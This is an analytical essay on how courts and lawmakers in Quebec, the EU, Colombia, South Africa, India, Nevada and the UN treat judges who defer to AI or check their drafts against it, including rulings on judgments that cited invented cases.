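Courts and lawmakers have begun to state in writing who has the authority to make judicial decisions, and most give it to a human judge. Few have considered the case of a judge who reaches a decision first and then asks a machine about it.

### The Quebec guidelines

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited case law that did not exist. According to National's *Where's the source for this?*, the judgment was for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case. The defendants are appealing, and allege that it relies on fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used artificial intelligence (AI), although Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, treats this as fact. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative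 AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the episode added urgency to the courts' work on rules.

In September 2026, Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts jointly published rules on judges' use of generative AI, meaning programs such as language models that produce new content. The text, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, describes judging as an exclusively human act and forbids judges to delegate any part of a decision to such a program.

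Judges may use generative AI for secondary tasks, such as arranging facts they have already identified into a chronology or finding a passage in a document they supply. They may also have it summarise testimony, provided the summary only describes what the witness said. The judge alone must decide which parts are relevant or credible, and must check the output against the source. This distinction will be hard to maintain, because a one-page summary of three days of testimony leaves out nearly all of it, and a program can't choose what to keep without treating some parts as more important than others.

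The guidelines rule out deferring to machine predictions. Judges should not use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or drafting any of the reasons for a decision, and they must not use it where its purpose or effect is to determine the outcome.

They also rule out most checking, mainly because draft judgments and a judge's notes on a pending case are confidential and should not be given to an AI tool. Judges may use AI to correct the language of their own writing, but not of draft judgments, an exception that CFJC Today and Lee both leave out. A Quebec judge therefore can't paste in a draft and ask whether other judges would agree with it.

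A secure program on the court's own computers would remove much of the concern about confidentiality, and the courts plan to revise the guidelines as such tools become available. The Superior Court has already tried something similar. It let judges use AI in a closed test environment for research, translation and help with draft judgments, but not for deciding cases (Millán, *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project*, 2025). According to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 volunteers, about 11% of the court's judges, took part between December 2025 and March 2026.

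If confidentiality stopped being a problem, the ban on checking would depend on the guidelines' broader advice against using AI for anything that directly affects a judge's power to decide. The guidelines also advise against letting AI steer the outcome. An alert that a judge's decision differs from the program's prediction arguably does that if it leads her to change the decision, though she could argue that the program determined nothing because she reread the file herself.

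The document has two other gaps. Older outcome predictors, which produce only a label or a probability, may not count as generative AI. And although some passages are worded as prohibitions, the courts describe the whole document as recommendations.

An optional checklist at the end comes closest to addressing machine checks directly. One question is whether the judge formed and recorded her own analysis before consulting the tool, which would reduce anchoring. Another is whether she can reject any suggestion without giving a justification, unlike judges who have to answer China's deviation warnings.

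### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI software more than it regulates judges. Annex III classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. High-risk systems are lawful if they meet certain requirements. Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, says that AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that the final decision must remain a human activity. The recital also excludes purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, from the high-risk category.

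The article *Artificial Intelligence in Courts and Dispute Resolution* separates assistive and procedural uses of AI from fully autonomous adjudication. The recital's objection applies only to autonomous adjudication. A program that compares drafts with predicted outcomes would probably count as high-risk, but a court could use it lawfully because the judge would still make the final decision.

The Act also does little to stop a judge from deferring to a system's output. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard the output. These safeguards are useful, but a judge can follow the output every time and still formally make every final decision. A recital guides how courts interpret the law but creates no separate duty.

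The Act's requirements for these systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

### A Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT afterwards

Colombia's Constitutional Court has ruled on a case in which a judge came close to checking a decision against a machine's answers. In January 2023 an appeal judge upheld an order requiring a health insurer to waive charges for an autistic boy's treatment and pay for his transport. The judge also asked ChatGPT questions and copied its answers into the judgment.

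In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court examined whether a judge or a machine had decided a boy's case. It found that the judge had, because the judgment set out the constitutional rules and relevant precedent and resolved the case before any use of ChatGPT. The judge had therefore not violated the boy's right to due process. But the court also found that the judge had not fully met the standards of transparency and responsibility. It told judges to follow twelve principles when they use AI, including human control, verification and not substituting AI for human reasoning, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance within four months.

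T-323 forbids judges to let a program replace their reasoning, but allows them to consult one after deciding. The court let the judgment stand because the judge had consulted ChatGPT only after deciding the case. This supports the distinction between deferring and checking, although the judge asked ChatGPT legal questions rather than comparing the draft with a predicted outcome. ChatGPT's answers did not change the result, so the court did not have to consider what a judge should do when a program disagrees.

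A weakness of the ruling is that the court inferred the order of events from the order of the written judgment. A judge could ask ChatGPT first, adopt its answer, and still write a judgment that begins with the constitutional rules and mentions the program at the end. A dated draft would be better evidence, and the record suggested in Quebec's checklist could provide one.

### Judgments that cite cases that don't exist

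The South African case *FJL v TGO* began as a dispute about school fees. A wealthy divorced father wanted to move two of his children from a private school to a public one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench, refused to allow the move and later ordered that the children stay at the private school while the father tried to appeal.

The father's lawyers then found errors in the judgment containing this later order. Some citations led to the wrong case, and some quotations combined passages from different judgments. The acting judge cited one case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs, but it did not exist. A senior law librarian confirmed the list of errors, and the mother's lawyers accepted it. The father's lawyers agreed that the mother's junior counsel had not supplied the false references.

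Three judges heard the father's appeal in Johannesburg and dismissed it on 31 July 2026. The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) records that two of them considered the order correct and declined to discuss AI. The third, Judge Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible source of the invented case, but made no finding that the acting judge had used it, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond.

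Opperman added that if "the true decision maker was a machine", this would have breached the acting judge's oath and the father's constitutional right to a hearing before a court. According to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, this appears to be the first statement by a South African judge that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional. The statement was not necessary to the result and does not bind other courts, so *FJL v TGO* does not decide whether a judge may delegate a decision to AI.

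Opperman accepts AI as an assistant for research, editing and drafting if the judge verifies its work, and contrasts this with AI as a decision-maker or "verifier of last instance". The opinion does not define that phrase. It would fit software that must approve a judgment before the judge can issue it, but not a private check that leaves the final decision to the judge.

India's Supreme Court took a stricter approach to false precedents in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v Jammu and Kashmir Bank*, decided on 2 July 2026. In a passage that Opperman quotes, it said that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law". Courts must set aside such a decision even if the false material did not affect the result. The Indian court set aside the rulings of two company law tribunals and sent the case back for a new decision.

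Under this rule, the losing party does not have to prove that a fake case influenced the judge. But the rule burdens the winning party, who may have done nothing wrong. In *FJL v TGO*, both sides agreed that the errors did not make the order void. Under the Indian rule, the children could have lost the order keeping them in their school, even though all three appeal judges thought the order was right.

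The Indian court also stated that its ruling does not affect the rightful use of AI. The ruling concerned false precedents, so it would not apply to a judge who copies a program's prediction and supports it with real precedents.

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on legal authorities that did not exist. The Tribune's *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks* reports that Judge Martin Sheehan held that an arbitrator cannot delegate the power to decide to another person, much less to a language model. The parties had gone to a human arbitrator, so the ruling does not settle whether two businesses could agree in advance to accept a program's decision, as Volokh suggests they could.

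*Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that the court also thought AI's rigid programmed logic was unsuited to exercising discretion. Rigid logic describes a fixed formula better than a language model, since GPT-4o sometimes gave different results when it decided the same appeal repeatedly in Posner and Saran's experiment. The objection to delegation is stronger because it applies to both rigid and flexible programs.

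### A judge's immunity in Nevada

In the United States, T. Matthew Phillips tried to hold the judge in his Nevada divorce case, Mari Parlade, liable for allegedly handing a decision to AI. Yona's *No Can Sue* recounts that Parlade denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a required heading, "MEMORANDUM OF POINTS AND AUTHORITIES". Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He inferred that AI had reviewed the motions and missed it, and that Parlade had not checked the result. This is weak evidence of AI use, since a hurried clerk could make the same mistake.

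Phillips argued that judges who leave a decision entirely to AI have not performed a judicial act and so lose their immunity from lawsuits over their rulings. A federal court dismissed the claim on 12 August 2026. It reasoned that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function" and that the dispute concerned a case before the judge (Berman 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*). Immunity applies even to judges who act maliciously or exceed their authority. The court did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman notes that nothing in the decision supports the allegation.

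Immunity only determines whether a judge can be sued, so the court's ruling didn't approve machine decisions. Phillips's remedy was to appeal or ask a higher court to intervene. But the case shows how limited a judge's accountability can be. Medvedeva and McBride want responsibility for judging to rest with humans, yet a losing party could not recover damages from a judge who adopted a prediction. There is a good reason for this limit, because judges might decide cautiously if losing parties could sue them, which would also damage their independence.

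### The right to a human judge

Satterthwaite's *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), a UN report, treats access to a human judge as part of the right to an independent and impartial tribunal. The UN Human Rights Committee regards that right as absolute, so on Satterthwaite's reading a state could not replace judges with programs even to clear a backlog. This expert interpretation of existing treaties does not bind courts.

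The report also describes how judges can lose independence while still making every final decision. Satterthwaite relays the UN Secretary-General's concern that judges may face reprisals for departing from a system's recommendations. She also cites a warning from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, that judges may come to give reasons for not following the system instead of reasons for their decision. Both warnings count much more strongly against compulsory checks than against private ones.

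The table compares how these texts treat the two practices.

| Text | Deferring to a machine | Checking a draft | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | Rule it out | Rule out giving drafts to AI tools, mainly for confidentiality | Recommendations |
| EU AI Act | Recital 61 opposes replacing the judge | Allows it if the system meets the requirements | Binding, but the recital only guides interpretation |
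| Colombia's T-323 | Forbids AI to replace the judge's reasoning | Accepts consultation after the decision | Court ruling, with principles for all judges |
| Opperman's opinion | Would breach the right to a hearing before a court | Seems to allow it if the judge has the last word | Not binding |
| India's *Singh* ruling | No general rule; concerns false precedents | No general rule | Court ruling |
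| Nevada ruling | No view on whether it is lawful | No view | Bars a lawsuit against the judge |
| UN report | Conflicts with the right to a human judge | Warns of reprisals and distorted reasons | Advisory |

### What a losing party can do

For most litigants, the practical remedy is an appeal. An appeal court can correct a legal error without finding out where it came from. In *FJL v TGO*, Opperman reconsidered the school dispute using real authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge. The father received a proper assessment of his case but still lost and had to pay costs. Opperman also decided to send the judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which disciplines South African lawyers, including those who serve as acting judges.

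The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) describes two American judges who withdrew their own opinions because of invented citations, which they traced to an intern and a law clerk. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeal court overturned a divorce decree after discovering that the trial judge's order relied on fake case law.

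It is harder to challenge a judgment whose reasons are legally sound but came from a machine. Lee points to *Cojocaru*, in which a trial judge copied large parts of the plaintiffs' written arguments. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. The party challenging the judgment has to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

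Lee thinks a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That seems right if the judge barely read the judgment, but a judge who studied the file and then adopted a program's wording might well pass. A judge who only checked her draft against a prediction would pass easily, since she had already decided the issues herself. In *Cojocaru* the other side could compare the judgment with the plaintiffs' arguments, whereas a litigant cannot see a program's draft or prediction.

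The Council of Europe's December 2025 guidelines on generative AI in courts include a section on the state's liability for damage the technology causes. If the state paid compensation, judges would not have to fear personal lawsuits, but a claimant would still need evidence that AI had caused the damage.

### Whether anyone would find out

The known cases came to light mostly because of false citations, which become rarer as software improves. Suppose a language model writes a judgment that cites 20 cases, and invents one citation in 100 on average. If the errors are independent, the judgment has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of containing at least one. With a better model that invents one in 1,000, the chance falls to about 2%. An outcome predictor that produces only a forecast leaves no citations to check.

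Without such an error, proof is very difficult. Webber Wentzel points out that South African law keeps judges' deliberations confidential and presumes that judges honour their oath. Even in *FJL v TGO*, where nobody disputed the errors, Opperman offered only a plausible explanation.

A duty on judges to disclose their use of AI would help, but most courts have not imposed one. Quebec's guidelines do not require disclosure. According to Webber Wentzel, judges in England and Wales generally don't have to describe their preparatory work, including any use of AI, and judges in New Zealand need not disclose using a chatbot under that country's guidance. By contrast, the Council of Europe's guidelines give parties a right to know which parts of a decision generative AI assisted. A draft policy for South African judges would reportedly require them to disclose any material contribution by generative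 AI to a court document and name the tool.

Once its high-risk rules apply, the EU AI Act will also require those who use high-risk systems to tell people when the systems help make decisions about them. Those people will have a right to an explanation of the system's role. These duties may not cover a judge who privately consults a general chatbot, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on what its developer intended it to do.

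Disclosure rules that focus on the text of a judgment can also miss cases where a judge checks her decision against a prediction. Suppose a judge drafts a ruling for a tenant, sees that a program predicts a win for the landlord, and changes her mind after rereading the lease. She writes every word of the new judgment herself, but the program may have affected who won. To cover this, a rule would have to require disclosure whenever a judge consults a prediction about a pending case.

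A court could enforce such a rule by logging every use of the software, but that would put judges under the same pressure as the Chinese systems do. Showing any prediction to both parties before the judgment and letting them respond would be safer. The Quebec guidelines similarly advise judges not to use AI to obtain outside information that could influence a decision unless the parties have had a chance to debate it. Disclosure would protect the parties, but it would also end private checks, which put the least pressure on a judge.

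Judges also have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) describes a federal judge who told the *Wall Street Journal* how he had used AI as an aid in a case on Texas election law. Appeal judges later mentioned the interview in a ruling and quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", though they weren't certain the interview concerned the case before them. In Colombia, the Constitutional Court could review a judge's use of ChatGPT because the judge had copied the answers into the judgment, and a judge who left them out would probably have avoided review.
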